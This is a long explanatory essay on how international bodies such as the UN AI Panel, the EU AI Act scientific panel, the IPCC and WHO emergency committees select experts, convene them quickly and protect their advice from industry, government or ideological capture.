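# Scientific expertise for a global governing body: how to get it quickly and how to keep it from being captured

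## What a global authority needs experts for, and what expert capture is

Governments set up international bodies to deal with problems that no country can manage alone, such as epidemics, air safety, nuclear materials and climate change. Most of these bodies only advise or coordinate, but a supranational authority stands above states and can make decisions for them, inspect them or set rules for them. Both kinds rely on outside scientists and practitioners because their decisions depend on technical facts that diplomats and ministers cannot check themselves. This gives considerable influence to a small number of advisers and to anyone who can sway them. Expert capture is the steady distortion of expert advice, or of the body that relies on it, to favour a particular interest or school of thought over the public purpose.

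Artificial intelligence is the newest field in which governments are trying to organise expertise globally. Older bodies in climate, health, ozone, nuclear energy and finance have done it for decades, and most of the evidence comes from them.

### The four tasks

A global authority needs experts to assess evidence, set technical rules, carry out inspections, and advise in emergencies. These jobs are done at very different speeds and require different people.

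Assessing evidence means reading the existing research and reporting what it supports and how firmly. It is usually the slowest of the four. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, takes six to seven years per assessment cycle, and its counterpart for biodiversity takes about three, according to Oweke in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Long cycles give reviewers time to go over the drafts, but AI changes too fast for that, so the UN's new AI panel has to report every year. Assessment also draws on the widest range of fields. For AI, it requires computer scientists, economists, lawyers, and people who study how AI affects jobs or elections.

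Setting technical rules means turning an assessment into requirements that a company can comply with or break, such as which tests a developer must run before releasing a model and what result counts as a failure. This work needs engineers, measurement specialists, lawyers, and people who have built the systems being regulated. A rule can take months or years to write, but it has to be ready before the technology has moved on. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) expected the speed of AI progress to make this hard for any international standard-setter.

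Inspectors check whether a particular laboratory or firm follows the rules, through audits, evaluations, and certification or licensing. They can schedule routine inspections in advance, but they need to resolve a suspicious result within weeks at most, while the evidence is still there. The work requires specialists in model testing, computer security, and, if the authority also tracks hardware, chips and data centres. People with recent experience in these narrow fields often gained it at the firms under inspection.

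In an emergency, a global authority needs an answer from experts within days, because governments will act with or without it. In 2009, the World Health Organization (WHO) convened an Emergency Committee to advise on whether the new H1N1 influenza was a pandemic. An authority also can't know in advance which fields it will need. An AI-assisted attack on a power grid calls for security engineers and grid operators, while misuse of AI to design a pathogen calls for virologists. A standing panel may have none of these experts.

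### Advising and deciding

In all four tasks, someone other than the expert usually makes the final decision. An advisory body tells decision-makers what is likely to be true or what would probably work, while a deciding body issues the rule, grants the licence or declares the emergency, and is accountable for doing so. Gopinathan, Hoffman and Ottersen (2018), in *Scientific Advisory Committees at the World Health Organization*, interviewed 35 senior WHO staff and found that they valued this separation, partly because they wanted to protect themselves. One described adding a caveat that a report gave the experts' opinions and not necessarily WHO's, so that the organisation could publish conclusions it was not ready to defend. Another said that WHO sometimes convened a committee for political cover when it did not much need the technical advice.

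The separation between advising and deciding is weaker in practice than on paper. *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002) observed that decision-makers often cannot judge a technical claim directly, so they judge it by who took part, how the work proceeded, and which organisation stood behind it. A minister in that position can formally refuse the advice but has few grounds for doing so.

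No global body today can make binding rules for AI. The nearest thing to a world scientific authority is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the UN AI Panel), which the UN General Assembly created by consensus in August 2025 through resolution 79/325. Its 40 members, whom the Assembly appointed in February 2026, produce an annual report on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. They present it to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the same resolution set up as a forum for all member states. They can also write briefs on single topics and update the Assembly up to twice a year. The Panel's mandate excludes military uses of AI. According to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the Panel, it will not set rules, enforce standards or prescribe policy. The Dialogue cannot regulate or enforce either.

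A body with power to bind would have to look quite different. Ho and colleagues listed eight functions that international AI governance might require and grouped them into four institutional models:

- A *Commission on Frontier AI* would build expert consensus on opportunities and risks, as the IPCC does for climate.
- An *Advanced AI Governance Organization* would set safety standards, help states to apply them and possibly monitor compliance. Its precedents include the International Civil Aviation Organization and the International Atomic Energy Agency.
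- A *Frontier AI Collaborative* would spread access to advanced systems through a public-private partnership, much as Gavi does with vaccines.
- An *AI Safety Project* would bring researchers and computing power together for safety research, on the pattern of the physics laboratory CERN.

The UN AI Panel roughly matches the Commission the paper proposes, and Yoshua Bengio, who co-wrote the paper, now co-chairs the panel. Nobody has built the Governance Organization, which would set rules and carry out inspections. The paper's eight functions don't include emergency advice, which looks like a gap because so much of the case for global AI governance rests on sudden, cross-border harm.

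### Why governments listen to experts

The standard favourable account of expert influence is *Introduction*, by the political scientist Peter Haas (1992), which opens a journal issue on knowledge and power. Haas defines an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in a particular domain and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers can use. Its members share values, beliefs about what causes what, standards for judging claims, and a practical project they think will improve human welfare. They need not be natural scientists.

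The argument starts with a government that hears of a threat to the ozone layer and may not know what its own interests are. Guessing other states' intentions won't tell it. It needs someone to explain the physical process and the likely consequences of acting or waiting. If its specialists belong to the same network as those advising other governments, the governments hear similar explanations, come to see their interests in similar ways, and find it easier to agree. Some of the specialists then gain positions in ministries and international secretariats, and the cooperation can last even after the powerful states that first held it together can no longer do so.

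Haas's contributors applied this idea to ozone protection, nuclear arms control and the management of whaling, among other cases. They also found that how far states follow the experts still depends on who holds power. In John Ikenberry's study of postwar economic planning, experts could agree only in areas away from the political fight. *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (Cross 2013) found that the concept had developed little since 1992 and that most studies looked narrowly at groups of scientists.

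Haas acknowledged that a community's advice carries its broader worldview, and that a community that gains bureaucratic power "insinuates its views" into international politics. This can happen whether or not the worldview is right. A network with worse ideas, or one that answers to a funder, can gain influence in the same way as the scientists who warned about ozone.

### What counts as capture

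The theory of capture grew out of the study of national regulators. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that an industry as a rule acquires its own regulation, which is then "designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Firms lack the state's power to coerce, so they try to use it to obtain subsidies, keep out new rivals, hold back substitutes or fix prices. One of Stigler's examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry to the US airline business and had not allowed a single new trunk line since its creation in 1938. He also compared the weight limits that 48 states put on trucks in the early 1930s. The limits were looser where farmers owned many trucks and tighter where railway hauls were short, where trucks hurt the railways most. The article has become the standard reference for regulatory capture, although Carrigan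 and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”* that it never uses that phrase.

The trouble with Stigler's method is that it infers the purpose of a rule from who gained by it, and somebody gains from nearly every rule. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, asked for more. On their definition, capture occurs when an industry, by its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Anyone alleging capture should therefore do the following:

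1. Offer an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could defeat.
2. Show that policy shifted away from that public interest and towards the special interest.
3. Show that the special interest deliberately pursued the shift, and did so effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

Carpenter and Moss accept that this high standard of proof will miss some real cases of capture, and they think false accusations are currently the bigger problem. They consider the Civil Aeronautics Board probably the closest American case to full proof, but even there some doubt remains about how much the airlines themselves brought about.

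They also treat capture as a matter of degree. Under weak capture, special interests reduce the benefits of regulation, but the public is still better off than with no regulation. Under strong capture, the public would be better off abolishing the arrangement or replacing it entirely. By the same distinction, a bias in an expert panel's reports is a reason to reform the panel, but to close it only if governments would be better informed without it.

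Intent is the hardest part of capture to show, and sometimes it may be absent. In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, Kwak (2014) asked what besides bribes and job offers might explain why American bank regulators sided with the banks so regularly before the crisis that began in 2007. Kwak's answer is "cultural capture", in which regulators take on the industry's outlook. They trust people who seem to belong to their own group, defer to people of higher status, and listen to people they know socially. In one of Kwak's anecdotes, staff of a new consumer-protection agency visited a large bank in 2010. When a bank executive mistook an employee of the bank's existing regulator for one of the visitors and introduced himself, the employee answered, "No, I'm one of you."

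Experts can influence governments through their status. Kwak cites an experiment in which participants offered more money to people marked as "stars" after a trivia quiz, even though the experimenters had in effect assigned the stars at random. Kwak reads the research as showing that status influences people most in areas where they find it hard to learn for themselves. Most governments are in much the same position on advanced AI.

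Cultural capture is harder to prove than ordinary capture because people always have several reasons for their beliefs. Kwak (2013) writes in a blog post, *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture*, that the difficult part of the work was distinguishing cultural capture from "plain old ideology".

### Where the pressure comes from

Carpenter and Moss focus on capture by industry but allow that unions or activists can also capture a regulator. International expert bodies face pressure from industry, governments, their own secretariats, and the experts' own school of thought.

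Companies fund much AI research, and Oweke argues that this skews the work towards commercial applications and away from effects on society. A panel that accurately summarises skewed research can produce a skewed report even if no member has a conflict of interest.

Governments can distort advice by choosing a panel's members, rewriting its summaries, or funding its work. WHO staff told Gopinathan and colleagues that the organisation's growing reliance on voluntary contributions was becoming a threat to its committees' independence. The donors include private foundations as well as states.

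The secretariat, the permanent staff who organise, fund and often help draft an expert body's work, can influence that work in less visible ways. At WHO, these staff clarify a committee's mandate, prepare its background papers and report its advice. One of them admitted being tempted to tell a committee that "this needs to be like this", and said it was a challenge to hold back.

A school of thought can take over a panel even when no outside party is trying to influence it. Experts who trained in the same places and share the same assumptions recommend one another, and eventually nobody on the panel questions those assumptions. A WHO official had seen colleagues rely on "a club of people" for their meetings, which led to a single view. The International Monetary Fund before the 2008 financial crisis is a well-known example.

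According to Oweke, the governments that negotiated the UN AI Panel wanted to shield it from companies and from the UN's competing agencies, and the richer countries fought hard to keep governments out as well. These worries do not include the experts' own assumptions, although drawing members from many regions and disciplines gives some protection against them. Carpenter and Moss's test also fits this source of capture badly, because a school of thought does not form intentions the way a trade association does. The evidence has to come instead from whether the advice leans the same way year after year, and whether the panel heard and answered people who disagreed.

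### Errors and convenient conclusions

An honest mistake does not mean that an adviser has been captured. Sound advice about uncertain matters will sometimes turn out wrong. Kwak gives the example of an American football team that gambles on fourth down and fails, but may still have made the right decision. Advice should be judged by whether it was reasonable given what people could have known at the time. Capture also involves a steady pattern, which a single mistake lacks. A run of mistakes that all favour the same party is much more suspicious, though its cause still has to be established.

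A conclusion isn't captured just because it suits an industry, since the industry is sometimes right. The paper by Ho and colleagues, for example, has eleven authors, of whom three worked at Google DeepMind and one at OpenAI, and it sketches institutions that might one day license those companies' products. This could be seen as firms designing their own regulator, or as people who understand the technology saying what they know. The affiliations are a good reason to read the proposals carefully, but a critic would still have to show that the proposals depart from the public interest in the companies' favour, and that the companies worked to bring this about.

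In the 2009 influenza pandemic, outsiders couldn't run that check because WHO kept the names of its Emergency Committee private. Its director-general, Margaret Chan, later said this was to protect the members from commercial and other influences. In 2010 the *British Medical Journal* attacked WHO for not publicly disclosing the members' interests. A formal review then found no evidence that commercial interests had influenced, or tried to influence, WHO's advice or decisions, and it recommended that WHO disclose such experts' names and relevant ties in future. If the review was right, secrecy had kept WHO from showing that its advice was free of commercial influence.

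### Three tests of useful advice

Advice can be free of capture and still do no good. Cash and colleagues concluded from studies of water management, agricultural research, El Niño forecasting and fisheries that information affects decisions only if its audience finds it credible, salient and legitimate. Credible information is scientifically plausible and technically adequate. Salient information is relevant to the choice the decision-maker faces and arrives in time. Information is legitimate if the process that produced it seems unbiased and fair, and seems to have considered the values and concerns of the people affected.

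A serious lack of any one of these qualities can make the whole effort fail. The Global Biodiversity Assessment addressed questions of little interest to the parties to the biodiversity treaty, who largely ignored it. The early IPCC concentrated on credibility, through peer review and careful vetting, and participants from developing countries began to ask why so few scientists from their part of the world were involved. *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (2003), a later journal paper on the same framework, found that efforts to put science to use are more likely to work when they raise all three qualities at once.

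These tests measure how advice looks to its audience, so a captured panel with eminent members and good procedures could pass them for years. Gopinathan and colleagues recognized part of this problem and replaced "credibility" with "quality" in their own study, because they held that some standards for scientific advice apply regardless of how outsiders perceive it.

Raising one of the three often lowers another. Suppose member states want guidance from WHO quickly. The staff have little time to find experts, so they call people they already know, "the usual suspects", as one official put it. The advice arrives in time, and the experts may be first-rate. But they come from one network, often in a handful of rich countries, and governments elsewhere can reasonably think that nobody asked them. An open call for nominations would address that complaint, but the guidance might then come too late.

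## How the experts are chosen

The United Nations filled its AI panel through an open call. The European Union did the same for its Scientific Panel, 60 independent experts who advise on enforcing the AI Act. The IPCC relies mainly on governments to nominate scientists. All three want excellent people and a balanced group, but they differ in who can block a good candidate.

### The UN AI Panel

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (resolution 79/325, 2025) required the Secretary-General to hold an open call with published criteria and then recommend 40 candidates to the Assembly. The call ran from 25 September to 31 October 2025. According to the United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates*, the post is unpaid, and applicants had to fill in a form in English and send a CV of at most three pages.

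Governments could nominate people, and the Secretary-General had to give those nominations "due consideration", but nobody needed a government's backing to apply. In Algeria, however, the University of Setif's *Call for Applications* told researchers to complete a "national validation step" by submitting their files to their home institution by 20 October.

The UN's artificial intelligence panel drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries. The International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies reviewed them, the Secretary-General said in the United Nations' *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight*. The same three bodies now supply the panel's secretariat, according to the United Nations. This arrangement fits poorly with the governments' wish, reported by Oweke,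 to shield the panel from the UN's competing agencies.

The resolution's only hard limits are that no more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation and that UN employees cannot serve. Beyond that, the Secretary-General had to consider expertise in AI and related fields, an interdisciplinary perspective, geographical and gender balance, and candidates from countries at different levels of technological development. The resolution doesn't weight these criteria or set a number of seats for any region, sex or discipline, so the reviewers had a lot of discretion.

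The General Assembly appointed all 40 panel members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* shows how little control this last step gave governments. Ukraine's delegate objected only to the expert Russia had nominated, but the Assembly was voting on the whole list. The American delegate called the panel itself an overreach of the UN's mandate. The Inquirer reported that the Trump administration also complained about "the nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the members. Whatever its motive, that complaint has some force, because UN offices eliminated more than 98% of the applicants before any government voted.

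### The EU Scientific Panel

Individuals also applied directly to the EU panel. The European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) allowed but did not require a statement from a national authority vouching for their expertise. Applicants needed a doctorate or equivalent experience, a proven scientific record on AI or its impacts, and independence from any company that provides AI systems. They also needed expertise in at least one of eight areas, such as evaluating models, offensive cyber capabilities, or measuring the computing power used in training. The UN's list of fields was much broader, running from robotics to international law. The difference makes sense because the EU panel helps enforce particular rules, while the UN panel surveys a whole technology.

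The Commission chooses the experts who advise it, and no outside body has to approve the list. It consults the European Artificial Intelligence Board, on which the member states sit, about how many experts to appoint.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets much more explicit quotas than the UN does. The panel should have between one and three nationals of each EU member state and of each associated country (Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), and these nationals must make up at least four-fifths of the panel. The minimum of one per country does not apply if a country has no qualified applicant or if meeting it would leave gaps in the panel's expertise. When two candidates are equally qualified, the Commission must prefer the one from the underrepresented sex.

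Applications closed on 14 September 2025, and the European Commission announced the 60 members on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). The Commission's published list has 49 nationals of EU and associated countries, one more than the minimum. Every member state has at least one expert, and Liechtenstein has none. Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Spain and Sweden each have the maximum of three. The remaining 11 experts include two each from the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada. One of the Canadians is Yoshua Bengio, who also sits on the UN's panel. Most of the 60 work in academia, and the others work in independent research, civil society or organisations linked to the public sector.

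### IPCC authors

The IPCC called for nominations for its seventh assessment in March 2025 and closed the call on 17 April. Tandon (2025) explains in *IPCC’s seventh assessment has record-high representation from global south* that experts usually have to apply through a national "focal point", often the country's environment or meteorology ministry, which forwards only some of the applications to the IPCC. Observer organisations can also nominate people, so some experts can bypass an unhelpful ministry.

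The bureaus of three working groups then choose the experts. The groups cover the physical science of climate change, its impacts, and ways of limiting it. Each bureau is a small committee of scientists whom the member governments elect. A bureau can also choose people nobody nominated if it knows their published work, according to the IPCC (2021).

The group on impacts, Working Group II, sets out its steps in the IPCC's *Report by Working Group II* (2025):

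1. Each bureau member read through the 1,541 nominations and picked 60 people.
2. From the resulting long list, the co-chairs proposed leaders for each chapter, and the bureau commented.
3. The co-chairs drafted whole chapter teams, going back to the full list where a field or region was missing.
4. The bureau pointed out gaps and overlaps and suggested other names.
5. The bureau met in Geneva on 30 June and 1 July to settle the teams.

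Working Group III's bureau members ranked the nominees independently before discussing them (IPCC, *Report by Working Group III*, 2025). In all three working groups, each chapter team should include at least one expert from a developing country, and normally two or more. The bureaus must also consider expertise, the range of scientific views, gender, and the mix of newcomers and experienced authors, but there are no numerical requirements for these.

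In August 2025, the IPCC announced 664 authors and review editors, chosen from 3,771 nominations across its three working groups. Many people were nominated for more than one group, so the number of individual nominees must be smaller. Women make up 46% of those chosen, up from 33% in the previous cycle. The share from developing countries and countries in economic transition rose from 44% to 51%.

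Working Group II's figures make it possible to compare the people chosen with those who were available:

| Region | Nominated | Chosen | Share of nominees chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 191 | 44 | 23% |
| Asia | 362 | 32 | 9% |
| Europe | 457 | 57 | 12% |
| North and Central America, Caribbean | 247 | 51 | 21% |
| South America | 153 | 31 | 20% |
| South-West Pacific | 131 | 34 | 26% |
| All | 1,541 | 249 | 16% |

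African nominees did well, but Asian nominees had the worst odds of being chosen, and nominees from the South-West Pacific, which includes Australia and New Zealand, had the best. So balancing by region did not simply move seats from rich countries to poor ones. We can't tell from the figures whether the Asian nominees were weaker, worked in crowded fields, or lost out because the bureau spread seats across regions. Women were somewhat more likely to be chosen than men, 19% against 14%.

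Previous experience made a bigger difference than region or sex. Working Group II chose 33% of the nominees who had already been IPCC authors or review editors, but only 13% of those who had not. The gap was similar in Working Group I, at 43% against 14%, according to the IPCC's *Report by Working Group I* (2025). Working Group III's figures show no such advantage, although it may have counted newcomers differently. Some of this preference is easy to defend. Review editors have to judge whether authors have properly answered thousands of comments, and Working Group II looked for people who had held senior roles before. The preference could also help a school of thought keep its place from one assessment to the next, but newcomers still made up about 60% or more of the authors in each group.

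### Passports and workplaces

A panel can look more international by nationality than by workplace. Half of the new IPCC authors are citizens of countries in the global south, but Tandon found that only 42% work there, which is still a record. Institutions in the United Kingdom have the most authors, 59, of whom 28 are citizens of other countries. The United States follows with 55, then Australia with 34, Germany with 32 and China with 29. IPCC scientists had told Tandon's outlet, Carbon Brief, that researchers from the global south often find it easier to apply through institutions in the north.

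CGIAR, an international network of agricultural research centres, employs 13 authors, more than any other institution. Imperial College London has 11 and the University of Cape Town 10. Jim Skea, who chairs the IPCC, worked at Imperial for almost a decade. Imperial is a major centre of climate research, so this doesn't show favouritism, but people know more about candidates from places where they have worked.

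The UN AI Panel shows the same pattern. The United Nations' *Panel Members* lists 19 women and 21 men. Fifteen are nationals of countries in the UN's "Western European and other" group, which includes the United States, Canada and Australia. Ten come from Asia and the Pacific, eight from Africa, four from Latin America and the Caribbean, and three from Eastern Europe. Yet four of the eight Africans hold university posts in Europe or North America. Two members are listed as American, but eight hold posts at American universities. Princeton and ETH Zurich each have two members, the most the resolution allows from one institution.

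If the point of balance is to bring in people who learned the subject in different places, a rule about nationality is only loosely related to that goal. A Senegalese scientist at Princeton may know things about AI in Senegal that an American colleague doesn't, but she shares her colleagues' seminars, funders and journals. The UN's limit on shared affiliations fits the goal better, although a panel could still draw its members from 20 similar universities.

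Most of the panel's 40 members hold university posts, and a few work for technology companies such as Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Computer scientists dominate. The exceptions include the journalist Maria Ressa, the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, and Sonia Livingstone, who studies children's rights online. Leslie Teo, who runs a language-model project in Singapore, used to be an economist at the country's sovereign wealth fund. The panel has few experts from other fields for a report that has to cover the effects of AI on work and politics, though it may consult outsiders informally.

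### The dispute over geographical balance

Critics of geographical balance worry that seats given out by region could have gone to better scientists. *Towards Consensus on AI Science and Governance* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, makes a more limited version of this argument. Panel members are unpaid, and scientists in the global south may already be short of resources in their existing jobs. The UN might therefore struggle to get the representation it wants, which would threaten the quality of the research and of policy based on it. The article also asks whether the UN wants the best possible research on AI or a fairer distribution of AI's benefits.

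Lack of money can reduce the number of experts a panel takes from poor countries, however good they are, which is an argument for paying experts. The resolution encourages donors to fund travel for participants from developing countries but provides no salary. The IPCC, whose authors are also volunteers, approved 130 extra trips so that more experts from developing and transition countries could take part in Working Group II. Even then, the bureau had to consider funding limits when it chose authors.

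The IPCC argues, however, that a mixed team is less likely to adopt one country's perspective or overlook questions that matter in particular regions. This is plausible. For example, Vukosi Marivate of the University of Pretoria, a member of the UN panel, co-founded Masakhane, a network for research on African languages. He is more likely than most to notice if evidence about chatbots comes almost entirely from English. But the IPCC gives this as its reason for mixing teams and does not estimate how much evidence the narrower teams missed.

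Supporters also argue that governments will not believe a panel that leaves them out. There is better evidence for this argument, since Cash and colleagues found that developing countries questioned the early IPCC on these grounds. In the Assembly's debate on the AI panel, the British delegate called its ability to reflect diverse perspectives essential to its legitimacy, and the Iranian delegate said that developing countries must have a voice. Balance doesn't persuade every government, and the United States voted against the panel even though it had as many nationals on it as any other country.

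### What a quota costs

A simplified calculation can illustrate how much expertise a quota gives up, though it does not describe the real panel. It assumes that each of 2,600 applicants has a single score for expertise, that the scores follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), and that the selectors know every score exactly. Scores are expressed in standard deviations, the usual measure of how widely scores spread around their average.

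With no quota, the selectors take the top 40 applicants, a fraction p = 40/2,600, or about 1.5%. The cut-off z is then about 2.16 standard deviations above the average applicant. The average score of those selected is φ(z)/p, where φ(z) is the height of the bell curve at z. This is 0.0387/0.0154, or about 2.5 standard deviations above the average applicant.

If the applicants are divided into five regional pools of 520 with the same spread of ability, and each pool has eight reserved seats, the share chosen is again 1.5%. The cut-off and the average ability of those chosen therefore hardly change, though there is a tiny loss when the strongest applicants happen to cluster in one region.

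Suppose instead that one region's average is half a standard deviation below the other four's, perhaps because its universities have less money. Scores are now relative to the average of the four stronger regions. Without a quota, the weaker region gets two or three seats and the panel averages about 2.46. With the quota, it gets eight seats, and its members average about 2.02. The other 32 members average about 2.52, and the whole panel averages about 2.42.

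The loss is only 0.04 because the quota replaces just five or six people. Those who lose their seats had only just qualified, with scores of about 2.1, and their replacements score about 1.8. The loss grows with the gap between the regions. If the weaker region is a full standard deviation behind, the panel's average falls from about 2.44 to 2.32.

Real pools also differ in size, which can matter as much as differences in quality. If every region again has the same spread of ability, but one supplies only 100 of the 2,600 applicants and still receives eight seats, its eight members come from the top 8% of its pool and average about 1.86. The panel's average drops from about 2.52 to 2.44, twice the loss from the half-point gap in quality. The IPCC's regional webinars addressed this problem by trying to widen the pool before nominations closed.

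The least realistic assumption is that selectors can see expertise perfectly. They have a three-page CV for each candidate, and they probably rely on publications, citations and well-known employers, all of which favour people at rich institutions. Suppose the half-point gap comes entirely from this bias and the regions are equally good. Choosing by score alone then gives a panel whose true average is about 2.49, and the quota raises it to 2.52. So a quota can slightly lower or slightly raise a panel's quality, depending on whether the gap in scores is real, which is hard for selectors to know.

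The model also leaves out the other constraints. The UN had to balance sex, discipline and level of development as well as geography, and each extra requirement shrinks the pool for a given seat. An authority that needs a specialist in a narrow field, such as the security of model weights, may have a handful of candidates in the world, and a strict nationality rule could exclude the best of them. The EU's rule lets expertise override the minimum of one expert per country, but not the maximum of three.

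A panel's quality depends on its mix of expertise as well as its members' individual scores. A thirtieth computer scientist probably adds less to a report on AI and employment than a first labour economist, even if the economist ranks lower on any general scale of AI expertise.

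## How experts can be called on quickly

The UN created its AI panel by resolution on 26 August 2025, and the panel first met 189 days later, on 3 March 2026. The European Commission took almost nine months after applications closed to announce its 60 experts. An authority can accept such delays when it sets up a body, but not every time it has an urgent question. To get an answer within days or weeks, it has to do most of the selecting, vetting and contracting before it knows the question. It can do this with a standing panel, a roster, a network of national institutes, or a committee convened for one emergency.

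### Four ways to keep experts within reach

A standing panel can be called on quickly because its members are already appointed. Members of the UN AI Panel serve for three years as UN "experts on mission", which means they have promised not to take instructions from any government or other source (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). They must also disclose potential conflicts of interest, so nobody has to vet them again for each new question.

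A panel also needs staff, money for meetings, and rules for drafting and settling disagreements. The UN's panel started without such rules. Oweke writes that governments could not agree on detailed principles and passed a vague resolution, which left the panel's leadership to devise its procedures. At the IPCC, a plenary of all member states sets the procedures. Once a standing panel is running, it loses time mainly because its members have other jobs and must agree with one another. It may also lack a specialist it needs.

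A roster is a list of experts vetted in advance who can be called on when needed. It can cover far more fields than a panel of 40, and it costs little because most of its members do no work in a given year. To use it within days, an authority needs current declarations of interests, contracts with agreed fees and confidentiality terms, and employers who will release people at short notice. For AI, some experts would also need security clearance or a developer's permission to examine an unreleased model.

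An official must also choose whom to call, which gives that official a lot of influence. He or she can pick very different committees of ten from a roster of 200 names, and does so when outsiders have the least time to object.

The UN AI Panel has no such reserve. *How the UN can play a constructive but limited role*, by the National Taxpayers Union, an American group that campaigns for lower taxes, proposed a wider network of scientists whom UN agencies could consult as needed and invite into the panel's working groups. The panel may already consult outsiders informally. In June 2026 its co-chair Yoshua Bengio told the General Assembly that the panel might set up a mechanism for doing so, according to UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026).

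National institutes have staff on the payroll, with equipment and clearances, so they can start work the same day. The hard part is agreeing in advance what they will share. For example, national laboratories have sent influenza virus samples to a few WHO centres since 1952, and the centres use them to advise on vaccine strains. But in 2007 Indonesia stopped sending samples of H5N1 bird flu because it expected foreign companies to turn them into vaccines it could not afford. Governments did not settle the terms of sharing until 2011.

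Several governments' AI safety or security institutes have formed a network. The UN AI Panel lists this network among the existing venues for discussion, each of which it calls "thematic, partial and ad hoc". The panel also found that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Calling on the network would be quick, but a handful of countries would be assessing frontier AI for everyone else.

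A committee convened for one emergency can have exactly the experts the event requires. It needs a roster of experts, a legal basis, and an official authorized to summon it. No global body has all of these for AI. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, ran exercises in April and June 2025 in which participants responded to a loss of control over AI at a leading laboratory. In *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, the institute reports that existing monitoring and response mechanisms lagged well behind what the models could do.

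### WHO's emergency committees

The World Health Organization has the best-tested system for summoning experts. Its legal basis is the International Health Regulations, the binding rules on how countries report and respond to disease outbreaks. The procedure works as follows:

1. The Director-General keeps a roster of experts in all relevant fields and must add one expert at the request of each country that is party to the Regulations.
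2. When an outbreak may amount to an international emergency, the Director-General picks a committee from this roster or from WHO's other expert panels. The choice depends on the expertise the event requires, with regard to geographical balance, and at least one member should be an expert nominated by an affected country.
3. The committee meets, often by video, and the affected country presents its views.
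4. The committee advises on whether there is an emergency and on what countries should do for the time being.
5. The Director-General makes the final decision.

In 2009, the United States reported its first cases of the new H1N1 influenza to WHO on 18 April. WHO lists the committee's first meeting a week later, on 25 April, and its second on 27 April. In the COVID-19 outbreak, WHO learned of a cluster of pneumonia cases in Wuhan on 31 December 2019, and the committee first met on 22 January. Its members were divided, and they advised declaring an emergency only when they met again on 30 January. The committee took much longer to meet during the West African Ebola epidemic. WHO announced the outbreak on 23 March 2014, but the committee did not meet until 6 August, when more than 900 people had died.

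WHO had the same kind of roster in all three cases, so the roster can't explain the difference. In 2014 most of the delay came before the Director-General convened the committee, and in 2020 some of it came from experts disagreeing over limited evidence. A faster way of contacting experts would not have solved either problem.

On 17 May 2026, WHO's Director-General, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, declared an emergency over an Ebola outbreak, caused by the Bundibugyo virus, that had spread from the Democratic Republic of the Congo to Uganda. He convened the committee on 19 May. The People's Health Movement's *PHM daily briefing of the WHO 79th WHA Meeting* (2026), written by activists who follow WHO's meetings, reports that he told member states this was the first time a Director-General had declared an emergency before convening a committee. WHO published the committee's recommendations on 22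 May, three days after it met. For mpox in 2024, WHO published the statement on 19 August, five days after the meeting.

Letting the Director-General declare an emergency before the committee meets makes a declaration faster. It also gives the Director-General more influence and the advisers less, because a committee that thought there was no emergency would have to contradict a decision that had already been announced. This offers some protection against a few experts having too much influence, but it removes a check on a Director-General who is under pressure from governments.

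These emergency committees can last for years, and the one on polio is effectively a standing panel. It first met in 2014, and WHO's *Statement of the Forty-fifth Meeting of the Polio IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) records that it met again on 14 May 2026, three days before the Ebola declaration.

### The UN AI Panel's first report

The UN AI Panel first met on 3 March 2026 and elected Bengio and Maria Ressa as co-chairs. It had to present something to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 July, so the members decided early on to write a preliminary report and leave a comprehensive one for later.

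They divided the work among seven groups:

- AI science and its likely course
- uses in science, health, education and agriculture
- economic effects
- security, systems and the environment
- human rights, information and democracy
- culture, individual autonomy and child safety
- management, governance and reliability

Members ranked the groups and joined those where they could contribute most. Each group had a volunteer facilitator who kept it on schedule but had no extra say over the content. Anyone on the panel could read another group's drafts and attend its meetings, and the whole panel met online every week.

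In April the members met for three days in Madrid and settled the report's structure and scope. Their discussions also led to a small editorial group, with at least one volunteer from each working group, to make urgent decisions about the text. This group met weekly and was open to any other member. Most members had two or three meetings a week, and the panel held over 60 virtual meetings. When the report came out on 1 July, Ressa told reporters that the panel had written it in "about a month and a half" and that its figures ran through May, according to UN Transcripts.

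The report came out 120 days after the panel's first meeting and 309 days after the founding resolution, so setting up the panel took longer than producing the report. The next annual report is due for the second Global Dialogue in May 2027, so the panel will have about ten months for it and won't have to be assembled again.

The members were volunteers. Three people at the United Nations University helped with the editing and drafting, and UN bodies supplied nine rapporteurs. Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic organisation, provided the money. Bengio credited the Madrid meeting with much of the panel's progress and asked governments to pay for more like it.

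The panel also saved time by building on existing work. Ressa said it had relied on the International AI Safety Report for its synthesis of AI's impacts and risks. Bengio chairs that report too, which has helped the two projects fit together but means they are not fully independent.

### Annual reports with updates, and the IPCC's long cycle

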